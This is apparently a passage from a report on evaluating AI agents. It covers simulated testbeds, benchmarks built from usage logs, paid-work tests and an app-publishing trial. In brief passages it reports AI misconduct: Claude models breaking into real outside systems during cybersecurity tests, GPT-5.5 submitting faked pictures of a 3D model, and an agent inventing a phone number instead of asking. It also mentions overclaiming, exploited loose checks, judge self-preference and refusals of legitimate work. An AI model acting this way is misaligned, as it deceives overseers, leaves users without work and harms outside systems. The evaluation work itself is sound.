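| CORE-Bench, on reproducing published research | Limits on numerical answers that were too strict | Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy underestimated by 17% |
| A cybersecurity evaluation | Missing Python packages | Performance rose by 10% once researchers installed them |

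The two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out. A missing package lowers the scores of only the agents that try to use it, and a loose check raises the scores of only those that exploit it, so either can change the ranking.

Pass/fail scores also don't show how serious a failure was. In some customer-service tests, agents charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount, which counts the same as asking for the wrong booking number. Such mistakes harm no one in a simulated shop, as long as the simulation is isolated from real systems. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected their supposedly simulated environment to the internet.

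Reading the logs can expose many of these faults, but it takes a lot of work when a single run fills a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task, so a model can competently review work it couldn't do itself. The false alarms in their airline study suggest that people still need to check what the model finds.

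### Changing one simplification at a time

Hanks's list of Tileworld's simplifications also works as a list of experiments for a modern testbed. Each simplification has a counterpart in a simple simulated shop, and the shop's builders can remove that counterpart.

| Simplification in Tileworld | Counterpart in a simulated shop | A version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very few actions | A handful of tools | The agent has all the tools that human staff use |
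| No indirect effects to reason about | A refund changes one record | A refund also affects stock levels and fraud checks |
| Complete, accurate and free information | Every look-up succeeds | Some records are late, missing or contradictory |
| Goals that barely interact | One customer with one request | Two customers want the last item in stock |

Suppose the builders test two agents in the original shop, then test them again after relaxing each of three simplifications separately, and finally after relaxing all three together. The scores below are invented.

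| Version of the shop | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 74% | +6 |
| Customers push back | 68% | 70% | −2 |
| Some look-ups fail | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| Refunds affect stock | 79% | 73% | +6 |
| All three changes | 55% | 64% | −9 |

Both agents do worse when look-ups fail, but A keeps most of its lead. When customers push back, B moves ahead. Separately, the three changes reduce A's lead by 8, 1 and 0 points. If these effects simply added up, B would lead by 3 points in the combined version. It leads by 9, so the changes must also interact. With ten simplifications, this design needs 12 versions of the shop instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. It can show that some changes interact but not which ones, and it can miss interactions that cancel out.

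The builders also need more runs than for an ordinary comparison, because a change in A's lead depends on four uncertain scores instead of two. If σ is the standard deviation of a score between runs and δ is the change they want to detect, each agent needs about

$$n \approx \frac{32\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs in each version, for the same 80% chance of detection as before. With a σ of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 5-point change takes three runs. A benchmark with only 50 tasks will usually vary more between runs and need more of them.

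Another way to study transfer is to measure how much work it takes. For the 1990 workshop, Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University proposed timing a system and its developer together, from when they receive a new task until the system can do it alone. The developer may reprogram the system during that time. A system's "diversity" is the set of tasks that the pair can complete in an acceptable time. This measure would suit a company that expects to adapt an agent before using it, though the result depends partly on the developer's skill.

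Even the most realistic version of the shop is still a simulation, so its builders need to check it against results from real customers. In the bank-support trial by Stoianov and colleagues, the version that won the offline comparison lost when real customers used it. A field trial can reveal such a reversal but usually not its cause. If relaxing one of the testbed's simplifications makes its results agree with the field trial, that simplification is a plausible cause. A single agreement is weak evidence, because a testbed that ranked two agents at random would be right half the time. Correct predictions for five separate pairs of agents would be stronger evidence if the builders wrote them down before the trials, because random guessing would get all five right only once in 32 times.

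## Turning records of real use into test problems

A field trial shows how an agent does with real customers, but few developers can run one for every new model. They can more easily build a test from records of past user requests, which also show how common each kind of task is. But most records can't become test problems, and those that can are often clearer, easier or less sensitive than the rest.

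Early tests built from records of real use graded single replies. WildBench, released in 2024, took 1,024 difficult requests from over a million chat logs and scored each reply against a checklist for that request (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, *K-Bench*, 2026). Unlike a request to explain a theorem, a request to fix yesterday's bug makes sense only with the user's files and the programs around them. Tests of agents therefore need environment reconstruction, which means rebuilding the files, services and other surroundings of a recorded request so that it can run again.

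### From 76,155 sessions to 281 tasks

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, did this for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Their logs came from employees of a single organisation, who used OpenClaw in their ordinary work. They grouped 450,766 logged calls into 110,170 sessions and kept the 76,155 in which the agent had tools available. Five more steps followed:

| Step | Left | What dropped out | Likely effect on the test |
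|---|---|---|---|
| Remove automatic messages | 40,713 | Templates, scheduled jobs and other messages that no user wrote | Small |
| Keep clear requests | 6,995 | Greetings, follow-ups, duplicates, requests with no clear aim and anything containing secrets | Fewer vague, sensitive or continuing requests |
| Keep requests with a checkable result | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions that left nothing to check | Probably easier |
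| Build candidate tasks | 414 | Requests not chosen, or too dependent on private services, passwords or unstable outside resources | Less work with outside systems |
| Review by hand | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or unrepeatable tasks | Clearer instructions than users give |

The 281 tasks amount to 0.37% of the 76,155 sessions. Some exclusions are harmless, such as dropping scheduled jobs or converting only some of the usable requests, but others change what the test measures.

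Removing private data also removes some kinds of work. Lv and colleagues rejected requests that contained secrets, replaced names and file paths, and used stand-ins for private services where they could. People then reviewed every task, and the team rejected any it couldn't make safe without changing its meaning. The test is therefore less likely to include tasks such as updating a live server or a customer's account, where an agent's mistakes can do a lot of damage.

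The third step probably makes the test easier, because it removes requests where the original agent failed and left no result to check, even if a better agent could have completed them. The bank-support test by Stoianov and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it includes only chats that the existing bot had failed to handle. Neither score estimates how often an agent would satisfy all the users whose requests were logged.

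Users also leave out details that an agent can find in the conversation or the open project, so Lv and colleagues rewrote each request as a complete instruction. In one example, the agent has to write a program that generates an animated video about the chain rule in calculus. The instruction specifies exactly where to save the file, names seven scenes, and sets the width, height and background colour. An ordinary request would probably be much shorter.

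The scorer runs seven checks on that file, including whether the program is valid code, defines at least six of the seven scenes, uses the right settings, and contains some Chinese text and a formula. An agent could pass with nearly empty scenes, since nothing checks whether the video explains the chain rule. A good program could also fail, because one check requires a closing block of code that the printed instruction doesn't mention. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checks can miss good design, poor security and useful partial progress.

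RealClawBench also counts how many of eight features each benchmark's instructions contain, such as naming a file, setting a limit or saying when the work is finished. Its own instructions average 6.37 features, compared with 4.73 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 3.85 for SWE-bench. The paper presents this as a sign of realism, but it counts the features in the rewritten instructions, so part of the high average may come from the rewriting.

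### Comparing the test with its source

To check whether these steps had changed the task mix, Lv and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If $p_k$ is the share of kind k in the logs, $q_k$ is its share in the test and $m_k$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no kinds of task. Suppose half the logged requests are bug fixes and half are questions about code, while the test has 70% bug fixes and 30% questions. The averages are 60% and 40%. The first sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4), or 0.029, and the second is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4), or 0.031. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.030.

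Lv and colleagues compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions in four ways:

| What they compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.0294 |
| Number of user messages | 0.0232 |
| Number of tools available | 0.0448 |
| Number of tool calls | 0.0233 |

The builders conclude that the filtering preserved the distribution of real use, but the figures support this less well than they appear to. The divergence for task type is about as large as in the example, where a fifth of the test problems would have to change type to match the logs. With five task types, a random sample of 281 sessions would typically have a divergence from the logs of only about 0.003. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the builders reserved some places for rare types of task.

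The result also depends on the categories. Lv and colleagues sorted the tasks differently when they compared RealClawBench with other benchmarks, and RealClawBench's divergence from the same sessions was 0.146. To match the logs, 27.1% of its tasks would have to change category. It was still much closer to the logs than SWE-bench (0.615) or Terminal-Bench 2.0 (0.905), though the categories describe OpenClaw use and so favour a benchmark built from that use. RealClawBench was also the closest to a later set of logs that had supplied none of its tasks.

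Even a divergence of 0 wouldn't show that the test is as hard as the original requests, because the test can have the right share of bug fixes but easier ones. Suppose half of users' bug fixes are simple and half involve a private service, and an agent solves 80% of the simple ones and 30% of the others. It would fix 55% of users' bugs. If the builders can rebuild mostly simple cases, and these make up 90% of the test's bug fixes, the agent will score 75% on bug fixes in the test.

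Lv and colleagues tried to preserve the mix of requests by choosing which ones to convert before applying the stricter quality filters. This sets a target for the number of bug fixes, but it can't recover the ones that nobody could rebuild as test problems. The match in tool calls is better evidence about difficulty, since long jobs tend to need more calls, but a short job can also be hard.

### A second set from later logs

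Fourteen models attempted the 281 tasks three times each. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 65.8% on average, and GPT-5.5 passed 65.0%.

Lv and colleagues then applied the same process to 11,638 later sessions, which yielded 34 tasks. This time GPT-5.5 led with 71.6%, about 10 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 12th place to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from fourth to ninth. The two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.67, calculated from the published scores.

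With 34 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 8 points, so many of these changes could be due to chance. The second set shows that the process works on new logs, which helps limit contamination, but it's too small to show whether the ranking really changed.

### Keeping the request and relying on judges

Brueckner and colleagues used real requests without rebuilding or rewriting them. They work for K-Dense, whose online agent analyses data and reviews literature for scientists. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept each user's first message word for word, along with any attached files. They then dropped 22 sessions because at least one of the nine models tested had refused the request. Of the remaining 178, 125 had attachments.

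This approach keeps vague requests and requests without a checkable answer, but it still leaves out parts of real use. K-Bench discards the user's later messages, so an agent that asks a clarifying question gets no reply. The models also ran without the product's scientific add-ons and its access to more than 200 databases. Because K-Bench excludes refused requests, its scores don't reflect differences in how often models refuse legitimate work.

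There was no answer key, so three language models scored the work: GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max. Each judge received the request, the final answer and a summary of the agent's actions, and could open the files the agent had produced. The researchers removed anything that named the model being tested. Each judge scored up to eight aspects of the work, such as scientific accuracy and honesty, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

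Lv and colleagues' results suggest that judges need this extra evidence. They compared a model's verdicts with human ones on their 281 tasks. The model agreed with people in 31.7% of cases when it saw only the task, the scoring criteria and the final answer, and in 81.5% when it also saw records of the agent's work and the results of the automatic checks. K-Bench's judges had records of the agent's work but no automatic checks, so they may be less accurate.

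In the pooled K-Bench results, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 8.04 and Claude Opus 5 second with 7.62. That order depends on a single judge, which was scoring itself and its closest rival:

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

Brueckner and colleagues measured this self-preference by taking the gap between a judge's score for itself and its average score for the other models, then subtracting the same gap in the other judges' scores. The result was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice its lead in the pooled results, and 0.11 points for Grok 4.5, the other judge that was also being evaluated.

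The judges ranked the nine models in much the same order overall, with a Kendall's W of 0.955 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). But they disagreed about how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2% of the runs fully successful, while Qwen3.8 Max rated 48.9% that way. No human scored any run, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what scientists would say. K-Bench is therefore better evidence of how the models compare on these requests than of how many of the requests they can handle.

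The researchers counted output files without a judge and found none in 47.9% of runs, although some requests needed only a written answer. The judges most often reported overclaiming as a fault, in 31.4% of their assessments. On 22 of the 178 requests, no model succeeded by majority verdict.

### Tasks modelled on logs

Each task in RealClawBench and K-Bench starts with a logged request from a particular person. Builders can also use logs to find out what many users ask for, then invent new problems of the same kind. Inventing the problems protects privacy and lets builders give each one a checkable answer, but the details no longer come from real use.

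*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,456,576 queries that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar queries. A language model read 100 queries from each of the 250 largest groups, rejected the groups that had no clear theme and described a typical scenario for each of the remaining 233. Developers then invented workspaces for these scenarios, with emails, spreadsheets, receipts and simulated apps. The finished benchmark has 100 tasks.

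Starting from the largest groups leaves out rare requests. The score also gives every task equal weight, however common the requests behind it. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that most tasks contain a complication, such as outdated records or similar-looking accounts. The developers added these complications, so the score doesn't show how often users would run into them. Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted tasks that gave "good signals on how the models were performing", which is a different aim from matching the logs.

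GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts on average across five agent harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. Grading is strict. In one task, the agent must pick a restaurant that suits a whole group and cite the files it used to choose. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed only 152, and 331 runs failed only because the agent left out a source.

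Giving the sources was part of the request, but an agent loses as many points for leaving one out as for sending the guests to a closed restaurant. A criterion of this kind appears in 77 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same work without the criteria on sources and outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first.

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 criteria. A task typically has seven or eight criteria and fails if any one of them fails, so the error rate for whole tasks may be higher. When the model graded the same 40 pieces of work several times, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

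The team behind Alibaba.com's Accio agent chose tasks for RealReplicaBench by commercial value instead of frequency. According to the Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, the team extracted about 200,000 workflows from 1.6 million conversations and narrowed them to about 2,000 of high value. It then kept 107 tasks that it could reproduce and check. Fortune (2026) describes what appears to be the same set under the name CommerceAgentBench.

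In one of these tasks, a purchasing manager called Dana returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to find the cheapest qualified supplier of a laptop stand among 20 candidates. The requirements are spread over ten emails and change partway through. Three suspicious messages ask for payment to a new account. The scorer makes 42 checks in 23 groups, and the agent passes only if every group is correct.

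An agent that got each group right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass such a task only 63% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best on the benchmark, completing 65 of the 107 tasks (60.75%), but an agent that does nearly all of each job correctly can get a score like this. An all-or-nothing rule makes sense if one error would lose the order, but it makes less sense if Dana would check the work and correct a wrong label.

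### Selecting requests by users' reactions

Users' reactions offer another way to choose problems. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 7,400 test cases built from over 70,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant, whose users had opted in. Explicit criticism was rare, with only 65 clicks on "dislike" in a sample of 40,000 sessions (0.16%). The researchers therefore also looked for indirect signs, such as a user rephrasing a question or replying too quickly to have read a long answer.

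The largest part of UXBench has 4,900 requests for which the assistant's original answer received negative feedback. A model trained on users' feedback grades each new answer as good or bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 26 models, with 57.1% of its answers graded good. Another part has 500 conversations in which the user has just complained. The best model on that part, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a good reply in only 12.8% of them.

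Building a test from failures makes it much harder than ordinary use. With the same scorer, models averaged 81.8% on WildBench and 45.9% on UXBench, though the difference in language may explain part of the gap, since WildBench is in English. Using failures also disadvantages models that resemble the original assistant, because the test leaves out the requests that assistant answered well.

In a balanced test, the scorer matched users' real feedback 77.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best general-purpose model (75.3%). At that accuracy, small gaps such as Gemini's half-point lead over GLM-5.1 are hard to trust.

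### Requests that disappear from the logs

A product's logs cover only its own users, such as one organisation's employees or one company's scientific customers. Other users may ask for different things, as the JetBrains study of coding sessions found. Builders can reduce this problem by combining logs from several products.

People stop asking for things the system can't do, which creates a bias that is harder to detect. Suppose users start with equal numbers of two kinds of request, and the system succeeds on 90% of one kind and 20% of the other. Each user whose request succeeds makes another of the same kind the next month, and each user whose request fails stops making that kind.

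| Month | Requests of the kind it handles well | Requests of the kind it handles badly | Share of the second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 900 | 200 | 18% |
| 3 | 810 | 40 | 5% |

If a new model raises success on the second kind from 20% to 80%, its score rises by 30 points on a test with the first month's mix. The score rises by less than 3 points with the third month's mix, so a test based on those later logs would make a major improvement look trivial.

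Nobody has measured the size of this effect for the benchmarks described here. UXBench provides a hint. In a sample of 2,000 conversations with a complaint, over 83% ended right after the assistant's poor attempt to fix the problem, though some of those users may have asked again later in another conversation.

In the short run, failure can have the opposite effect on the logs, because users may retry a failed request, so that it appears several times. Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones in their 40,000 sessions. Retries would make a test harder unless the builders remove them, as Lv and colleagues did.

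Builders can collect a fresh sample of logs after each upgrade, once users have adjusted their requests, but people who have left the product won't appear in it. To find out what those people wanted, builders have to ask them or look at work that people do without the product.

### Consent and privacy

These benchmarks handle users' permission in different ways:

| Benchmark | Basis for using the logs | What others can obtain |
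|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | The organisation's rules on employee data | Rewritten tasks with private details removed |
| K-Bench | The product's terms of service | Scores, but not the requests |
| ShellBench | Users opted in | 20 invented tasks intended for release |
| UXBench | Users opted in | Cases with identifying details removed |

K-Bench keeps requests closest to their original form and raises the most serious privacy questions. Brueckner and colleagues sent the messages and attachments to nine outside model providers without checking for or removing personal details. A third of the requests concern clinical work or health. The researchers used services set up not to retain the data, but the users had not individually agreed to the test or been notified of it.

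Asking for consent can also bias the sample, because people with sensitive work may be less likely to share their logs. An opt-in sample may therefore contain fewer medical or legal problems than the product handles. If the requests are kept secret instead, other groups can't repeat the evaluation. Outsiders can check K-Bench's arithmetic from the scores that the company plans to release, but they can't test a new model on the same requests. The company could run other groups' models on its private set, or publish a second set of invented tasks and report how closely the model rankings on the two sets agree.

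### Testing what the filters removed

Builders can measure some of the losses by drawing a random sample of the requests that each filter rejected, having agents attempt those that can still run, and asking people to grade the results. If an agent passes 65% of the finished test but only 40% of 50 rejected requests, the gap would be too large to dismiss as chance, because the second figure has a standard error of about 7 points. It would show that the filters had made the test easier.

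This check can't cover a request whose files are gone or whose service is private. In those cases, the user who made the request could try a new agent in the original workspace and report whether the result was usable. This takes the user's time and the test can't be repeated exactly, but the files can stay on the user's computer.

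## Tests taken from industry, paid work and live services

Usage logs record only what people have already asked an AI system to do. To cover other work, test builders can adapt problems from industry, buy finished projects from freelancers, or test an agent on a live service such as an app store.

### From an airport to a planning problem

Planning researchers long tested their programs on invented puzzles, and critics accused them of being obsessed with toy examples. The organisers of the 2004 planning competition started instead from five applications, including airport ground traffic, oil pipelines and the restoration of power after a fault. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2011) describes how they turned these into standard problems. The organisers wanted realism, but they also needed problems that the planners of the time could solve and that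 would separate strong planners from weak ones.

Wolfgang Hatzack, who had written his doctoral thesis on ground traffic, supplied a simulator for the airport problems. It included Frankfurt, Zurich and Munich, but the organisers used Munich because the other two proved too large.

| | Airport | Pipesworld |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed | The layout of a real airport, the rules against collisions, and the unsafe zones behind running engines | Pumping liquid into one end of a pipe pushes other liquid out at the far end |
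| What they simplified | Planes move between fixed segments instead of along a continuous path | Liquid comes in indivisible batches instead of continuous amounts |
| What they dropped | The aim of minimising total travel time | Goals that ask for an amount of a product |

Replacing the original aim can change which plan is best. Airports want to minimise the total time planes spend travelling on the ground, but the competition's language had no convenient way to measure how long a plane waits, so the organisers asked planners to minimise the arrival time of the last plane instead. Suppose three planes start together. One plan gets them to their destinations in 4, 5 and 10 minutes, a total of 19. Another takes 9 minutes for each, a total of 27. The second plan wins under the competition's rule because its last plane arrives a minute earlier.

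The pipeline problems lost more of their original detail. A real depot needs a certain amount of a product, from any batch, but the competition's goals named specific batches. If the network holds five identical batches and the depot needs three, any of ten combinations would supply the depot, but only one meets the goal. The organisers named specific batches to avoid listing every combination. They admit that they simplified the pipelines so drastically that they could just as well have invented the problem.

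The organisers still saw two advantages in starting from an application. First, the benchmark can keep structure that someone inventing a problem might not think of. In a pipeline, for example, moving one batch moves everything else in the pipe, which was not true of any other transport problem they knew. Watson and colleagues had already found that realistic structure can change which scheduling algorithm does best. Second, as planners improve, later researchers can look to the real application to see which details to restore.

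Another difficulty was that 11 of the 19 planners entered could handle only the simplest form of the competition's language or slight extensions of it. Organisers of earlier competitions had dealt with this by deleting the more interesting constraints from the simple versions. In one problem about lifts, this allowed the planner to order passengers in and out. The 2004 organisers instead translated many of the constraints into the simpler forms. The translation kept the exact meaning of the airport's safety rules, but for events at fixed times, such as a landing that will block a runway, it added artificial steps to every plan. Planners did much worse on those versions, so a low score partly reflected the translation.

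### How MIPLIB selects optimisation problems

In optimisation, users often write their problems in a standard mathematical form already, so a library can collect them without rebuilding them. MIPLIB is a library of mixed-integer programs, which have the form

$$\text{minimise } c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to } Ax \le b, \quad \text{with some of the } x_j \text{ whole numbers}$$

A company might use a mixed-integer linear program to decide which warehouses to open and how much to ship from each. The x values are the decisions, c holds the costs, and A and b express limits such as a warehouse's capacity. The decision to open a warehouse has to be a whole number, 0 or 1, but a shipment can be any amount.

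Contributors submitted 5,721 problems for *MIPLIB 2017*, the sixth version of the library. The selectors kept 1,065 for the collection and chose 240 of those for comparing solvers. To help them choose, they measured features of each problem and recorded how existing solvers performed on it, then wrote their requirements for a diverse and balanced set as mixed-integer programs and solved those programs.

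The equations and data of a submitted problem can come directly from practice, and anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting its values into the constraints. But someone has already turned the business problem into equations, so the test covers only the last stage of the job.

Balancing also deliberately changes the mix of tasks. If 1,000 of the 5,721 submissions had been timetabling problems, a random sample of 240 would contain about 42 of them, and the selectors might keep far fewer. This stops one prolific contributor from dominating the results. A solver's average over the 240 problems therefore doesn't estimate its average in industry. A random sample wouldn't provide that estimate either, because it would reflect who chose to submit problems.

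### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 240 freelance projects. People judge the results, since most paid work has no equations to check. The researchers, mainly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already completed them. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

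In one project, the client wants five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, showing features such as a replaceable battery in the stem. The agent gets the brief and five pictures, and has to deliver the animations and the 3D models.

Three evaluators then compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. They vote on whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

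The evaluators know which work came from the AI. In 2025 this probably mattered little, because many failures were obvious. Evaluators found 35.7% of the AI's submissions incomplete and 17.6% corrupted, and some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Knowing the source could matter more now that more of the AI's work is close to the human standard.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but such agreement is weak evidence of good judgment when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. In a more useful check, two of the researchers re-examined 50 random projects and found no good work that evaluators had rejected. The true rate of such errors could still have been as high as 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at the time.

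| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The previous record was 4.17%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second to Fable 5 with 8.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the choice of projects can't explain Fable 5.2's lead.

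The rise since 2025 reflects more time, more money and a built-in reviewer as well as better models. In the first round, agents spent $2.34 per project on average and never more than $30, and one of the main harnesses stopped them after an hour by default. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the July results, describes a new harness in which a second agent inspects the work like a demanding client and sends it back for corrections. Agents had up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and the others $50.

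The same report describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the agents roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 building design. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an automation rate of 2.1%, but the projects Grok 4 completed were worth $858 and those Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed were worth $1,280.

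### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. The graded subset has 220 tasks, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

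The blinding is imperfect. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

In autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, with 47.6% of its work ranked as good as the expert's or better. Newer results commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model, as Kapoor and colleagues point out in their paper on open-world evaluations. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the 47.6% because the grader is different.

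Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with "catastrophic" making up about 3% of all ratings. In another 23%, the expert preferred GPT-5's version. In the rest, the expert judged that a client could use GPT-5's work, although the human's was better.

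Even a high win rate may save little time, because someone has to check the work. Suppose an expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't better. The expert then works faster by a factor of

$$\frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

where H is the time the expert needs alone, M is the model's time, R is the time for checking and w is the win rate. For GPT-5, H averaged 404 minutes, R was 109, M was about 4.5 and w was 39.0%. The factor is 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 246), or 1.12, although the model alone was 90 times faster than the expert. An expert who also accepted work that was merely usable would save more. If this meant redoing only the 29% of losses that graders rated bad or catastrophic, the factor would be about 2.2.

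In autumn 2025, GPT-5 beat the experts on 39.0% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. One likely reason for the gap is that GDPval includes many reports, spreadsheets and presentations, while video, 3D models and graphic design make up much of the Remote Labor Index. Remote Labor Index projects also tend to take longer, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks.

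### Professional projects scored by code

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the human judgment with code. More than 250 experts contributed past projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks that run on a virtual computer. By June 2026 the set had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, 323 of them still awaiting final checks. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private because tasks with automatic scorers are also easy to train on.

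Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet, plus a graded score. In a machining task, for example, the agent writes the instructions that guide a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the agent scores 0. Otherwise the score depends on how closely the finished part matches the intended shape. For a minority of tasks, such as video editing, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result and code adds up the answers.

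GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best of the configurations tested, earning full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code earned them on 22.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 150 tasks. The agent program also mattered, as Claude Opus 4.7 reached 20.4% in Cursor, a coding program, and 13.2% in Claude Code.

The tests include 38 tasks that Sun and colleagues chose for their difficulty, and no configuration earned full marks on more than one of them. Because of that selection, the near-zero scores don't show that agents are useless for almost all professional work. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 11.2% on these tasks and 64.7% on the easiest group.

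| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Finished freelance projects | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own work | Projects that experts had already completed |
| Judge | People who know which work is the AI's | Experts who see unlabelled work | Mostly code |
| Standard for success | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | As good as the expert's work or better | Full marks on every check |
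| Best result, with date | 41.3% (November 2026) | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 24.0% (June 2026) |

### An agent publishes an app

In all three tests, the client is no longer involved and nobody outside the test responds to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations to cover cases where someone does respond. They describe these evaluations along five dimensions, none of which is decisive alone. Their own trial, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app, fits all five reasonably well.

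| Dimension | What to ask | The app trial |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms? | It submitted the app to Apple's real review process |
| Complexity and duration | Would the task take a person days or weeks, with many dependent steps? | It lasted more than ten days, mostly spent waiting for Apple |
| Number of tasks | Are there few enough to study each one closely? | One |
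| Human intervention | Can people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested? | They stepped in five times |
| Method of evaluation | Does the judgment depend mainly on reading logs? | The researchers checked whether Apple published the app, and studied the logs |

A test can lack one of these features and still belong in this category. An Anthropic researcher had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agents worked in an isolated environment, but the project was one long task that people studied closely.

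For the app trial, Kapoor and colleagues gave OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They asked for a simple app because they were mainly interested in the paperwork. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

Four of the five interventions were unavoidable. Apple's rules required some of them, and one followed a crash in the agent's software. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it had already received. After asking for help, it found another stored key and carried on.

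The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. The checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without being told to, the agent then delegated them to smaller helper agents and shortened its notes, and the cost fell to $3 an hour.

The logs also contained a problem that could not be seen from the outcome. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking the researchers. They had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Apple also approved the app despite a sound switch that did nothing and visible formatting errors in one of its store pictures, so approval is weak evidence of quality.

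### What one success shows

The trial shows that an agent available in early 2026 could get a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. One example is enough to refute a claim that agents can't do something. The trial also justified warning Apple that it may soon receive large numbers of such apps, which Kapoor and colleagues did four weeks before they published.

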